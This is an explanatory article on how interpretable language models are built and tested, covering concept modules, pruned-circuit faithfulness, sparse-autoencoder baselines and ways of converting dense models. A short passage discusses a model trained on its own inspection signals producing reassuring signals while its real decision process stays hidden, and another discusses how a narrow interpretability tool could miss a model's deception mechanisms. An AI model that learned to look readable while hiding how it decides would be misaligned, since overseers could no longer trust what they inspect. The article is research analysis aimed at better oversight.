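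The other failure affected interpretability directly. The known and unknown concepts stayed well separated for the first two-thirds of pretraining, then began to carry overlapping information. The independence loss rose sharply, peaking at about 2.7. By then most tokens were blanks, and the output layer was relying more on the model's own predicted concepts than on the correct labels. Madsen and colleagues blame this combination, but their evidence is mainly that the changes happened at the same time. They had not seen the combination cause trouble in the small models.

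Two other measures also got slightly worse later in the run. The match between concept vectors and their names peaked at nearly 4 out of 5 in the first third and ended at 3.73, although more text was expected to improve it, based on the small models. The concept loss fell early and then rose slowly. Only concept contribution kept rising, from 0.62 to 0.85. The changing share of blanks may explain some of this, but interpretability did not simply improve with compute over the longest run available.

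Mid-training reduced the independence loss from 1.907 to 1.546, helped by an extra penalty that kept the residual separate from the known concepts. Instruction training then raised it to 2.863, higher than either prediction. This increase could not have shown up in the small models, because their training stopped before the instruction stage.

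## Do the explanations match what the models compute?

A short, clear explanation of a model can still be wrong. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs. Researchers mostly test it by intervention: they change something inside the model and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. Weight-sparse circuits, concept modules and sparse autoencoders have all passed such tests, but a wrong explanation can also pass some of them.

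### Ways of removing a part

A circuit is *sufficient* for a task if it still performs the task after a researcher removes everything outside it. It is *necessary* if the model fails when the researcher removes only the circuit. Neither test shows that the circuit works the same way on its own as it does inside the full model.

The result also depends on what the researcher substitutes for the removed activations. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on half of all inputs and 12 on the other half. A later unit, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer, switches on whenever the first unit's activation exceeds 11.5. A researcher who believes the first unit is irrelevant could test this in three ways.

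| Method | Replacement value | Effect on the later unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Always off |
| Mean ablation | 11 | Always off |
| Resampling | 10 or 12, taken from a random input | On half the time |

Only resampling reveals the mistake. The other two methods fix the unit at zero or at its mean. It never has either value in normal use, and zero is much further from its usual range than the mean is.

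*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is stricter still. As Gao and colleagues describe it, replacing an irrelevant unit's activation with one from any other input must not worsen the model's performance, and activations that the explanation treats as equivalent must be interchangeable. For example, if a neuron is said to mark "inside a list" and has activations of 3 and 5 on two such tokens, swapping them should not change the model's answer. If it does, the neuron's exact activation carries information that its label leaves out.

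Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. Activations with the same label are interchangeable on some tasks but not on others, and in early experiments resampling was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation. They still defend mean ablation as a reasonable compromise, arguing that unnatural activations should damage a circuit's performance much more often than they improve it, so the method is unlikely to make a bad circuit look good.

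They also found mean ablation better than *activation patching*, which replaces activations with those from a closely matched prompt. In one of their tasks, the two prompts use the same variable name but give the variable different types. Swapping activations between them has no effect on the part of the circuit that copies the name, so patching misses that part. Patching gave good scores more easily, but the circuits it found were unsatisfying.

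### Circuits that the full model does not use

Drori published a replication on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. It used new weight-sparse models trained on simple English stories. The three tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and a full stop or a question mark.

The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, so Drori then asked whether they matched what the models compute.

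One check tested pruning on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, but 30 is still few enough for a person to study and explain, and the explanation would describe something the model never does.

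Earlier studies had found that similar searches can succeed on image tasks even in networks with random weights. One commenter objected that a large enough heap of scrap metal will contain a usable screw, and the screw's shape still reveals what it is for. A circuit's structure can likewise reveal what the circuit does, but it doesn't show whether the original model used that circuit.

Even on sensible tasks, some nodes behaved differently after pruning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another detected questions only after pruning. In the pronoun task, an attention head in the full model attended from the last word to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels responded strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. A researcher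 reading the circuit would therefore miss how the full model finds the name.

The clearest test of whether these differences matter used the two-name task. In "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, and two different rules fit all of those sentences.

| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
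|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him |
| Rita | Peter | her | her |
| Leo | Peter | him | her |

The full model gave the correct word an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender, as in the last row, so it must have been relying on something better than the second name. Drori ran the pruning search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits gave the correct word a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. They passed the sufficiency test by using a rule that the full model did not depend on.

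### How pruning can mislead

These results show a gap in the defence of mean ablation. A pruning search tries many combinations of nodes to remove and keeps those that improve the score, so it can find the rare cases in which unnatural activations help, even if they usually do harm.

Drori identified one way this happens. Transformers rescale the vector in the residual stream before converting it into scores for each word. Suppose this vector has a component of 1 towards the right answer and 10 in other directions. After the vector is rescaled to length 1, its component towards the right answer is about 0.1. If pruning shrinks both original components to 0.2, the one towards the right answer is five times smaller than before, but after rescaling it is about 0.7. A few parts of the model that contribute little can then produce a confident answer that they could not have produced in the full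 model.

To prevent this, Drori reused the full model's scaling factors, and the circuits became much larger. Reusing the factors doesn't seem to be enough, because it made the circuits better on same-gender sentences in the wider of two models but worse in the narrower one. Drori suspects that luck in the choice of pruning settings may explain some of the difference.

As a more general remedy, a commenter who works on parameter decomposition recommended removing random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or having an adversary choose the most damaging subset. A faithful circuit should work whichever subset is removed. Removing all the outside nodes at once can hide effects that cancel. If one node raises the score of the right answer by 4 and another lowers it by 4, deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so both seem irrelevant even though deleting either alone would change the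 score by 4.

The commenter's group had seen similar problems with its own pruned graphs, so it trains its decompositions with adversarial removal. The adversary needs limits, because it could otherwise break even a good circuit by exploiting random noise on particular inputs. In the commenter's work, the adversary has to choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of inputs.

Drori's conclusion is only about the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. The experiments also used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation in almost every comparison. In hindsight, Drori thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. OpenAI's published circuits use mean ablation, so they may be more faithful than Drori's.

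Gao and colleagues don't discuss the replication in their paper. They write that full confidence in the circuits will require some form of causal scrubbing, although they claim validation "with considerable rigor" in their ICML abstract. The necessity test addresses only part of the criticism, because nodes that the full model needs may function differently there than in the pruned version.

The sixteenfold difference in circuit size is now less certain. It shows that a sparse model contains smaller sets of nodes that can do a task, but the model may not use those sets. Drori proposes choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then comparing sparse and dense models again. If the faithful circuits in sparse models are nearly as large as those in dense ones, much of the case for weight sparsity would disappear.

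Some evidence for readable sparse models, such as the correct prediction about long lists, avoids this problem because it comes from unpruned networks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also left the rest of the network intact when they removed a weight, so there was little room for the effects of removed parts to cancel out, and they tested each weight across a broad sample of text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* points out in its abstract that a component can have different functions on different kinds of input, and that a study of one task would reveal only one of them. The share of weights with reliable rules is modest, but this result is harder to dismiss than the circuits.

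### An exact sum with an incomplete name

Steerling-8B has a much stronger guarantee for one kind of intervention, changing a concept's activation in the concept module. Because each word's score is an exact sum, the change always has the predicted effect, and there is no pruning search that could give a misleading answer.

The guarantee says nothing about whether the concept's name is right. In the earlier example from Madsen and colleagues, a "sports" concept also encodes gender, a problem known as *concept leakage*. Some invented numbers show the consequence. Let *a* be the activation of "sports", and suppose that the score of "he" exceeds the score of "she" by

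gap = 4*a* − 3,

where the −3 comes from everything else in the text. If the model sets *a* to 0.9 for men's matches and 0.6 for women's, the gap is 0.6 for the men and −0.6 for the women. The "sports" concept is active in both cases, but its exact strength decides the pronoun.

Lowering *a* by 0.3 still lowers the gap by 1.2, as the sum predicts. But someone who turned down "sports" to make a text less sporty could change "he" to "she" without understanding why. An auditor looking for gender bias could miss it, because no concept in the explanation would have "gender" in its name.

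Ordinary language-model training encourages leakage, since any extra information in an activation can help predict the next word. To counter this, training often replaces the model's own activations with correct labels, which only mark a concept as present or absent and can't also carry information about gender. An earlier design by Koh and colleagues always trained the output layer on the correct labels. The recipe for Steerling-8B starts that way but lowers the share of correct labels to a minimum of one half during pretraining, and relies on them less in mid-training. Whenever the model's own activations are used instead, training still encourages leakage. Once the model is in use, it has no correct labels and relies entirely on its own activations.

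None of the four interpretability measures directly tests for this kind of leakage. The independence loss compares all the known concepts together with all the unknown ones, so it can't detect gender hidden within "sports". It also measures only linear relationships. For example, if a known activation is equally likely to be 0, ½ or 1, and an unknown one is on unless the first is ½, their covariance is zero even though the first completely determines the second. Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the output layer adds contributions linearly. This works for dividing up a score, but a low value doesn't prove that two concepts have separate meanings.

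The exact sum also doesn't explain how the transformer below it works. In a model that screens loan applications, the sum could show that "credit risk" raised the score of "decline", and blanking out the applicant's postcode could show that the postcode mattered. Neither would show how the layers got from the postcode to "credit risk". The unnamed concepts and the residual, which Madsen and colleagues kept to preserve capability, also add to each score without a meaning fixed in advance.

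### Training a model to look readable

A LessWrong post about Guide Labs' Steerling-8B release raised the more basic objection that the model could appear interpretable while its concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post compared the training method to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. Such training may teach the model to produce reassuring signals without changing what it does. The author had read only the company's blog and asked specialists to comment.

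The technical report doesn't mention the post, but the design it describes answers part of the objection. The concept vectors are terms in the sum that produces each score, so any active concept with a nonzero contribution affects that score, unlike a concept shown in a separate display with no connection to the output.

The design doesn't rule out a subtler version of the problem, in which training rewards the named concepts for matching the Atlas labels while the unnamed concepts and the residual determine most of the model's output. The concept contribution measure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it would not reveal this. The share from named concepts alone would be more informative.

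Steering is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. Mid-training taught the model to respond when someone adds a concept's vector, so a successful response shows that the training worked. It doesn't show that the same concept was behind the model's unsteered answers. Suppression is even weaker evidence. Besides changing the hidden state, it directly lowers the scores of all words that the concept's vector favours, by an amount that doesn't depend on whether the concept was active. A word such as "Wiley" would become less likely even if the publishing concept had played no part in the prediction.

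### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Madsen and colleagues present their concept module as a remedy for the weaknesses of post-hoc methods. Much of the evidence on sparse autoencoders comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether an autoencoder could pass the usual tests without finding a model's real features.

They started with artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each data point combined about 20 of them. They trained four types of autoencoder on this data, giving each the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, three types accounted for about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. One of these three found only 3 of the 3,200. The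 fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%, possibly because it strictly limits how many features can be active for each input.

An autoencoder can rebuild most of a vector from directions that aren't true features, as a rough calculation shows. For any vector in 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about one third with it. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about a ninth of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times would leave (8/9)²⁰, or roughly a tenth, of the original squared length.

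In a second test, the artificial features varied widely in how often they occurred, as real features do. The three weaker types recovered 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. They found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is worrying for safety work, since researchers may care most about behaviour that a model rarely shows.

Korznikov and colleagues next trained autoencoders on the activations of two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with versions whose training was deliberately restricted. The first version kept its random feature directions fixed throughout training. The second fixed the detectors at random, and training could adjust only each feature's threshold and direction. The third let the directions change, but only within a set distance of their random starting points.

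On some tests, the handicapped versions did almost as well as normal ones. In one test, a language model described a feature and then used the description to predict which passages activate it. Normal features scored 0.90, and features that stayed near their random starting points scored 0.88. Another test used the single best feature to detect a concept such as positive sentiment, and autoencoders with random directions scored 0.70, the same as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues explain that when an autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance.

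The test closest to a real intervention is fact editing. The researchers take the model's representation of "Paris" and replace some of its feature values with those for "Tokyo". The edited model should say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. A trained mask determines which features to swap, and the score is the average of success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. The table gives this score for one type of autoencoder and the reconstruction result for another, both on Gemma.

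| Version | Share of variance rebuilt | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Detectors fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The version that equals full training could still learn a great deal, although its directions start out random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows it a similarity of 0.6 with some learned direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The two versions with a fixed part scored clearly lower on both measures, so full training produces something that random parts do not.

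A trained mask also makes the editing test easier to pass because, as with pruning, a search over many units can combine parts that have no clear meaning on their own into a successful edit. A good editing score is therefore weak evidence that any particular feature is meaningful, even if the autoencoder as a whole has learned something useful.

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing current tests, not passing judgment on sparse autoencoders. They suggest that new autoencoders should outperform these baselines by a wide margin. They did not test transcoders, which researchers use to trace circuits in Claude, and they don't claim that their results apply to transcoders. Their artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike features in language.

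Two autoencoders trained on the same model may also learn different features. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. Madsen and colleagues treat such disagreement as evidence that the features are not uniquely grounded in the model. Alternatively, if a model has far more features than an autoencoder can hold, each autoencoder might find a different selection of genuine features. The results on artificial data suggest that two autoencoders would agree more on common features than on rare ones, but they do not test this. In either case, a researcher can't treat the list from a single autoencoder as the model's complete vocabulary.

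### Comparing the interventions

The evidence from interventions differs in kind as well as strength.

| Approach | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse circuit | Give the unpruned model a long nested list | It failed as the circuit predicted |
| Individual sparse weights | Keep a weight only where its rule applies | 15% passed reliably in the best model |
| Concept module | Change a concept's activation at the output layer | Scores change by exactly the predicted amount |
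| Sparse autoencoder | Swap feature values to edit a fact | 0.72–0.74, against 0.57–0.63 with a part fixed at random |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Reverse features as Claude adds two numbers | One answer matched the prediction and another was off by one |

The concept module's result is the only exact one, but the arithmetic of the last layer guarantees it. The bracket prediction is a more convincing test of understanding, because it could easily have failed and the researchers didn't alter the model to make it succeed. However, it concerns only one simple behaviour in a small model of Python code. The transcoder experiments are the only ones in the table that used a frontier developer's production model, but they were coarse.

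Drori expects the transcoder graphs to be more faithful than pruned circuits, because the method for simplifying them doesn't directly optimise the model's performance on a task. Drori also wants someone to check this by looking for graphs that make wrong predictions about new prompts. The same test would suit the other approaches: use an explanation to predict what an unmodified model will do on unfamiliar inputs, then count how often the prediction is right.

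## Can interpretability be transferred to an existing dense model?

Training a readable model from scratch repeats the work of building capabilities that a dense model already has, so several groups have tried starting from a trained dense model. Gao and colleagues leave the dense model unchanged and train a readable partner to imitate it layer by layer. The partner is useful only if the dense model works the same way. Other groups train the dense model further to make part of it readable. An organisation that wants explanations from this second method has to deploy the converted model in place of the original.

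### Bridges

Gao and colleagues pair the dense model with a weight-sparse one. A *bridge* connects the two before every attention block and every MLP, so two 4-layer models have eight bridges. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates back. Both multiply their input by a matrix, and the encoder then sets all but the largest outputs to zero. A bridge is much like a sparse autoencoder, except that its features are the sparse model's channels, and a researcher can follow the weights that connect one channel to another.

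The sparse model and the bridges train together towards four goals:

1. The sparse model should predict the next token, as in ordinary training.
2. The encoder's output should match the sparse model's activations, and the decoder's output should match the dense model's. The loss for this is the squared error, scaled by the size of the activations.
3. If the early blocks of the dense model process a text and an encoder passes the result to the later blocks of the sparse model, the final predictions should match the dense model's own.
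4. The same should hold in the other direction, with sparse blocks first and dense blocks after the decoder.

The last two are *hybrid forward passes*, which matter because a bridge could match most of an activation vector and still miss a small part that later layers depend on. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on every mixture of sparse and dense blocks, but eight blocks allow 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, so they use only passes that switch models once.

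After training, a researcher can use the sparse model to edit the dense model's activations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sparse channel is 3 after a double quote and −3 after a single quote. Making a double quote look like a single quote then requires a change of −6. The decoder's row of weights for that channel is a direction in the dense model's activations. Adding −6 times this row to those activations, after a correction for the two models' different scales, should change how the dense model represents the quote type. Gao and colleagues vary the strength of the edit from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full −6).

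### Two edits to a 4-layer model

Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks, using one 4-layer dense model and a different 4-layer sparse partner for each.

The first was the string-closing task. Pruning the sparse partner for this task gave a circuit much like the one they had found in a sparse model trained alone. They chose a channel that records the quote type just before the last attention block. They then gave the dense model a double-quoted string and edited the model as if the string had opened with a single quote. The model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

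The second task is to predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True` in Python code. One channel before the last MLP is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which need a colon. The researchers gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and moved this channel towards its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to produce a colon, though the effect was weaker than in the first task. They describe this as consistent with having partly edited the model's representation of the line.

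These results show that the bridges can carry a variable from one model to the other. They are much weaker evidence that the dense model computes that variable in the same way. Researchers can already steer a dense model with a direction taken from a pair of contrasting prompts, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing how the model produces that direction. A bridge is more useful than such a direction only if the sparse circuit also explains the dense computation. Researchers could test this by editing an earlier step of the sparse circuit, such as the quote detector, and checking whether the dense model's later steps change as the circuit predicts.

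Gao and colleagues called the results preliminary when they announced the work, and two tasks on one very small model are a narrow test. The method also needs the heavy compute of weight-sparse training, because the sparse partner model has to reproduce everything the dense model does.

### Bridging only one kind of behaviour

To reduce the computation needed, Gao and colleagues suggest training the sparse partner on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving refusal, deception or goal-seeking. With fewer behaviours to reproduce, the partner should need fewer nonzero weights and less training text. They do not estimate how much computation this would save.

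The frontier model would still have to process every training example, and each bridge would have to span the model's full hidden dimension. Hybrid passes also take more compute as depth increases. With eight bridges, running the later sparse blocks from every possible switch point means running 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 blocks, or 4.5 full passes, and the dense blocks require the same amount again. A 100-layer model would have 200 bridges and need about 100 full passes in each direction, unless each training step used only a few of the switch points.

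Choosing the domain is also difficult. A partner trained on known examples of deception might explain those but miss a different mechanism that the dense model uses elsewhere. Many of Drori's pruned circuits failed similarly on new sentences. A bridge trained on a narrow domain could help a developer investigate a suspected mechanism, but it could not rule out others.

### Making attention sparse after pretraining

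Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the dense model itself. An ordinary attention head gives every earlier token some weight, however small. They add a switch for each pair of tokens, which is on with a probability that depends on how well the query *q* matches the key *k*:

probability that the switch is on = σ(*q*·*k*)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When a switch is off, no information passes between the two tokens in that head. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, so the pretrained weights load directly.

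Further training then reduces the expected number of open switches while holding the prediction loss at a chosen target. It minimises

open switches + λ × (loss − target)

and adjusts λ along the way. When the loss is above the target, λ rises and better predictions take priority. When the loss is below it, λ falls and more switches close. Nobody has to choose the final level of sparsity in advance, and it can differ between heads and texts.

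| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Attention connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. For OLMo, a loss increase of 0.04 nats raises perplexity by about 4%, so the abstract's claim that the models keep their original loss is slightly overstated. OLMo also kept most of its performance on a selection of benchmarks. The training passages were short, 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. If the percentages count only pairs where a token can attend to itself or an earlier token, a GPT-2 head makes about five connections in a 64-token passage.

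Draye and colleagues needed 61 attention heads to explain 90% of the dense GPT-2's preference for the right answer on a copying task, but only 9 for the sparse version. Across the tasks they tested on both models, the sparse versions' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections. They tried zero and mean ablation on each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit, so these are best-case sizes for both the dense and sparse versions.

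Sparse attention also helps explain why information moves between tokens, something the attribution graphs from Ameisen and colleagues leave out. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues traced how features for "large" raise the score of "small". In the sparse GPT-2, five heads carried 80% of the effect, compared with more than 40 in the original. With so few heads, they could work out which features caused each one to attend to "large". Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. They did this only for GPT-2, because training a cross-layer transcoder for OLMo would have taken too much compute.

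The MLPs keep their dense weights and may still rely heavily on superposition, so this conversion makes it easier to see which tokens exchange information, but not what that information means.

### Adding a concept layer

A concept module can also be added to a pretrained model. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, first did this for text classifiers built on small pretrained models. Each classifier has 208 to 476 concepts, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews, and its decision has to pass through them. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of an ordinary fine-tuned classifier's on all four datasets. When the researchers removed "overpriced", 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate model classified 79% of those as mentioning high prices.

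Generating text is harder, because a few hundred concepts cannot determine every word. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a concept bottleneck may discard information that the task needs but the concept list leaves out. For generation, Sun and colleagues therefore added a second set of neurons with no assigned meanings, much like Steerling-8B's unknown concepts. Both sets feed the layer that scores the next token.

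The model can then make its predictions through the unnamed neurons instead of its concepts. To discourage this, Sun and colleagues train a linear classifier to detect the concept from the unnamed neurons, while training those neurons to make the classifier's predictions no better than chance. The layer that scores the next token is also linear, so this blocks the most direct way to bypass the concepts.

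These models start from Llama3-8B and use the datasets' own labels as concepts. In the table, detection is how often the right concept neuron is the most active. Steering is how often the model writes text of the requested class when someone increases the matching neuron's activation.

| Dataset | Classes | Detection, with and without the classifier | Steering, with and without the classifier | Perplexity, with the classifier and for ordinary fine-tuning |
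|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 96.4%, 96.8% | 82%, 57% | 116.2, 84.7 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 98.6%, 98.3% | 95%, 69% | 13.0, 6.6 |
| AG News | 4 | 94.4%, 94.2% | 85%, 52% | 18.3, 12.5 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 99.2%, 99.3% | 76%, 21% | 37.6, 41.5 |

The detection and steering columns together show why conversion can fail. Without the extra classifier, the concept neurons recognise the right class almost perfectly, but changing them has much less effect on the text, so a developer who checked only detection would think the conversion had worked.

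The capability lost is harder to judge because the test covers only fluency on four narrow datasets, not whether the model kept its knowledge or its ability to reason. The test uses perplexity, which measures how well the original Llama3-8B predicts the generated text (lower is better). Perplexity nearly doubled for Yelp, but Sun and colleagues consider such differences small because broken text scores around 500. The explanations are also far coarser than Steerling-8B's, since each model has at most 14 concepts.

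*Concept Layers* (2025) proposes a less disruptive conversion that can be applied at any layer. It projects the hidden state onto directions for chosen concepts, needs no labelled examples and adds no learned parameters. According to the paper, the converted model keeps its performance and continues to agree with the original. This agreement is evidence that the model keeps its capability, but only weak evidence that it is readable. A hidden state with 4,096 entries can be recovered exactly from its projections onto any 4,096 independent directions, whatever they are named, so a full set of named concepts can still carry information that the names don't describe.

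### Turning dense layers into experts

In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) replace a trained MLP with a *Mixture of Decoders*, a layer of tens of thousands of small specialists. Like a transcoder, the layer learns to reproduce the MLP's output, but they want it to be accurate enough to replace the MLP permanently.

An MLP multiplies its neurons' activations *z* by a matrix *D* to produce its output. In the new layer, each expert has a list of numbers *c* that rescales the entries of that output. If the output is (2, 4) and an expert's list is (1, ½), the expert produces (2, 2). A gate picks a few experts for each token, and the layer adds their results, weighted by the gate's scores.

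Sharing *D* makes it feasible to store the experts. For GPT-2, 21,490 experts with separate matrices would need about 51 billion parameters, whereas the shared design needs 37.7 million for the whole layer, still about eight times as many as the original MLP. The gate also has to score every expert, which adds computation when the model runs.

The largest model tested was Llama-3.2-3B, with 86,015 experts in a layer. At every level of sparsity, the new layers raised the model's loss less than transcoders of the same size did. They trained 108 layers across four models, several designs and several levels of sparsity. That is too few to convert whole networks, so the results describe replacements of individual layers. In a fully converted model, the errors could build up across layers.

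The experts were about as readable as transcoder features. Some predicted the topic of a news article well, and turning up an expert often gave the generated text a common theme. But the neurons in *z* stay dense, so a label for an expert describes when it is active but doesn't explain most of its calculation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes a similar difficulty with MOLT, a related mixture of linear transformations whose matrices are complicated to analyse. Oldfield and colleagues also found that one expert tends to handle a transformation common to all tokens, while the others specialise. They could train layers without this shared expert, but those layers performed slightly worse.

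*The Expert Strikes Back* suggests that experts could make language models easier to interpret. In a model trained as a mixture of experts, the router sends each expert a limited range of related tokens, and the expert's neurons tend to respond to fewer concepts than those in a dense model, so a researcher can treat the whole expert as one module. But this evidence comes from models that had experts throughout pretraining. Layers converted from a dense model gain routing but still divide up the work as the dense model did.

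| Route | Largest model | Capability lost | Readability gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges, Gao and colleagues | 4 layers | None, since the dense model is unchanged | A sparse partner whose edits carry over on two tasks |
| Sparse attention, Draye and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Loss up by about 0.04 nats | 5 to 97 times fewer attention connections per circuit |
| Concept layer, Sun and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | Perplexity of generated text 0.9 to 2 times that of ordinary fine-tuning | 2 to 14 concepts that can steer the output |
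| Experts, Oldfield and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, individual layers | Less than with transcoders | Experts about as readable as transcoder features |

### What conversion saves, and what it may leave behind

The main argument for conversion is that it reuses pretraining. Sun and colleagues report that adding their concept layer took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Oldfield and colleagues trained their layers on 480 million tokens, less than 0.04% of the text used to train Steerling-8B. A converted model can also start from a stronger base. Llama3-8B was trained with about 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B, and a company that converts it benefits from that compute without repeating the training. When a better dense model appears, the company can convert that one too.

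The main argument against transferring interpretability to an existing dense model is that the model may keep relying on its old representations, even after readable ones are added. The steering results without the extra classifier are direct evidence of this. The pretrained network had already learned to predict words without the concept neurons, and further training put little pressure on it to use them. Removing concept information from the unnamed neurons helped, but only for the few labeled concepts.

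Madsen and colleagues favor building the constraints in from the start. Their objection to post-hoc explanations applies less clearly to conversion, because conversion trains the model to use new variables. Their scaling experiments did not test adding the concept module later. Steerling-8B became easier to steer during mid-training, long after its main representations had formed, but it had contained the concept module throughout.

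Draye and colleagues leave the same question open for sparse attention. They say a penalty applied during pretraining might produce simpler circuits than one applied later. A fair test would train two models with the same total compute, adding the constraint to one at the start and to the other near the end, and then compare how capable each model is and how well it can be steered.

### Do sparse and dense models learn the same circuits?

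People use the converted model itself, so conversion avoids the question of whether two separate models work alike. That question matters when researchers study small sparse models to understand other models. Gao and colleagues say it is plausible that transformers learn the same *motifs*, or recurring wiring patterns, whether they are sparse or dense and at every scale. This claim is weaker than saying they learn identical circuits, but if true, it would be enough to tell researchers what to look for.

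Their evidence that the two models share a mechanism is only behavioural: both fail on long lists and have difficulty with the same tokens. In the sparse model, the failure on long lists closely follows the strength of the channel that records nesting depth. Finding a matching signal in the dense model, and showing that it weakens in the same way as lists get longer, would be much stronger evidence. Bridges could help researchers find that signal.

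Sparse attention provides some evidence that sparse and dense models share mechanisms. On the copying task, the sparse GPT-2 used *induction heads*, a well-known pattern in dense transformers that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The account of the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" also agrees with one that Kamath and colleagues published in 2025. But the sparse GPT-2 began with the dense model's weights, so it was likely to keep some of the same mechanisms, whereas a sparse model trained from random weights would not inherit any.

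Language models can add correctly by different mechanisms. Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on attention connections. Both gave correct sums. The sparse model attended first to the digits it had to add and then, if there was a carry, to the carry. The ordinary model spread the information over all the tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a third method, with two parallel paths. Someone who studied only the sparse model would understand correctly how it adds, but would look for the wrong mechanism in Claude.

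## What deployment requires of an interpretable model

A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan can choose which model to use, so an interpretable model with 8 billion parameters is large enough if it handles loan applications well. A developer deciding whether its newest model is safe to release has to understand that particular model, which may have been trained with thousands of times as much compute, so a smaller interpretable model can't take its place.

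### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions in areas such as criminal justice and medicine should use models that people can read directly. She objects to explaining a black box with a second model that imitates it. The imitation can't be perfect, because a perfect one could replace the original. If the two models agree 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which ones to trust.

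An imitation can match a model's predictions well and still be wrong about the reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An imitation that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. A judge who relied on the imitation would then conclude that the model predicted rearrest because the defendant is black, even though the model never used race.

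Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm found the list by minimising

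share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. A short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her evidence comes mainly from structured data (tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or debt). In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the results and correcting the data helped much more.

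Language models work on text, which has no such columns, and a list of three rules cannot summarise a contract. But Rudin allows for several degrees of interpretability, from full transparency to light constraints on a model's form, and Steerling-8B is near the lightly constrained end. She suggests that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, whereas a single token from Steerling-8B can have 160 concept contributions.

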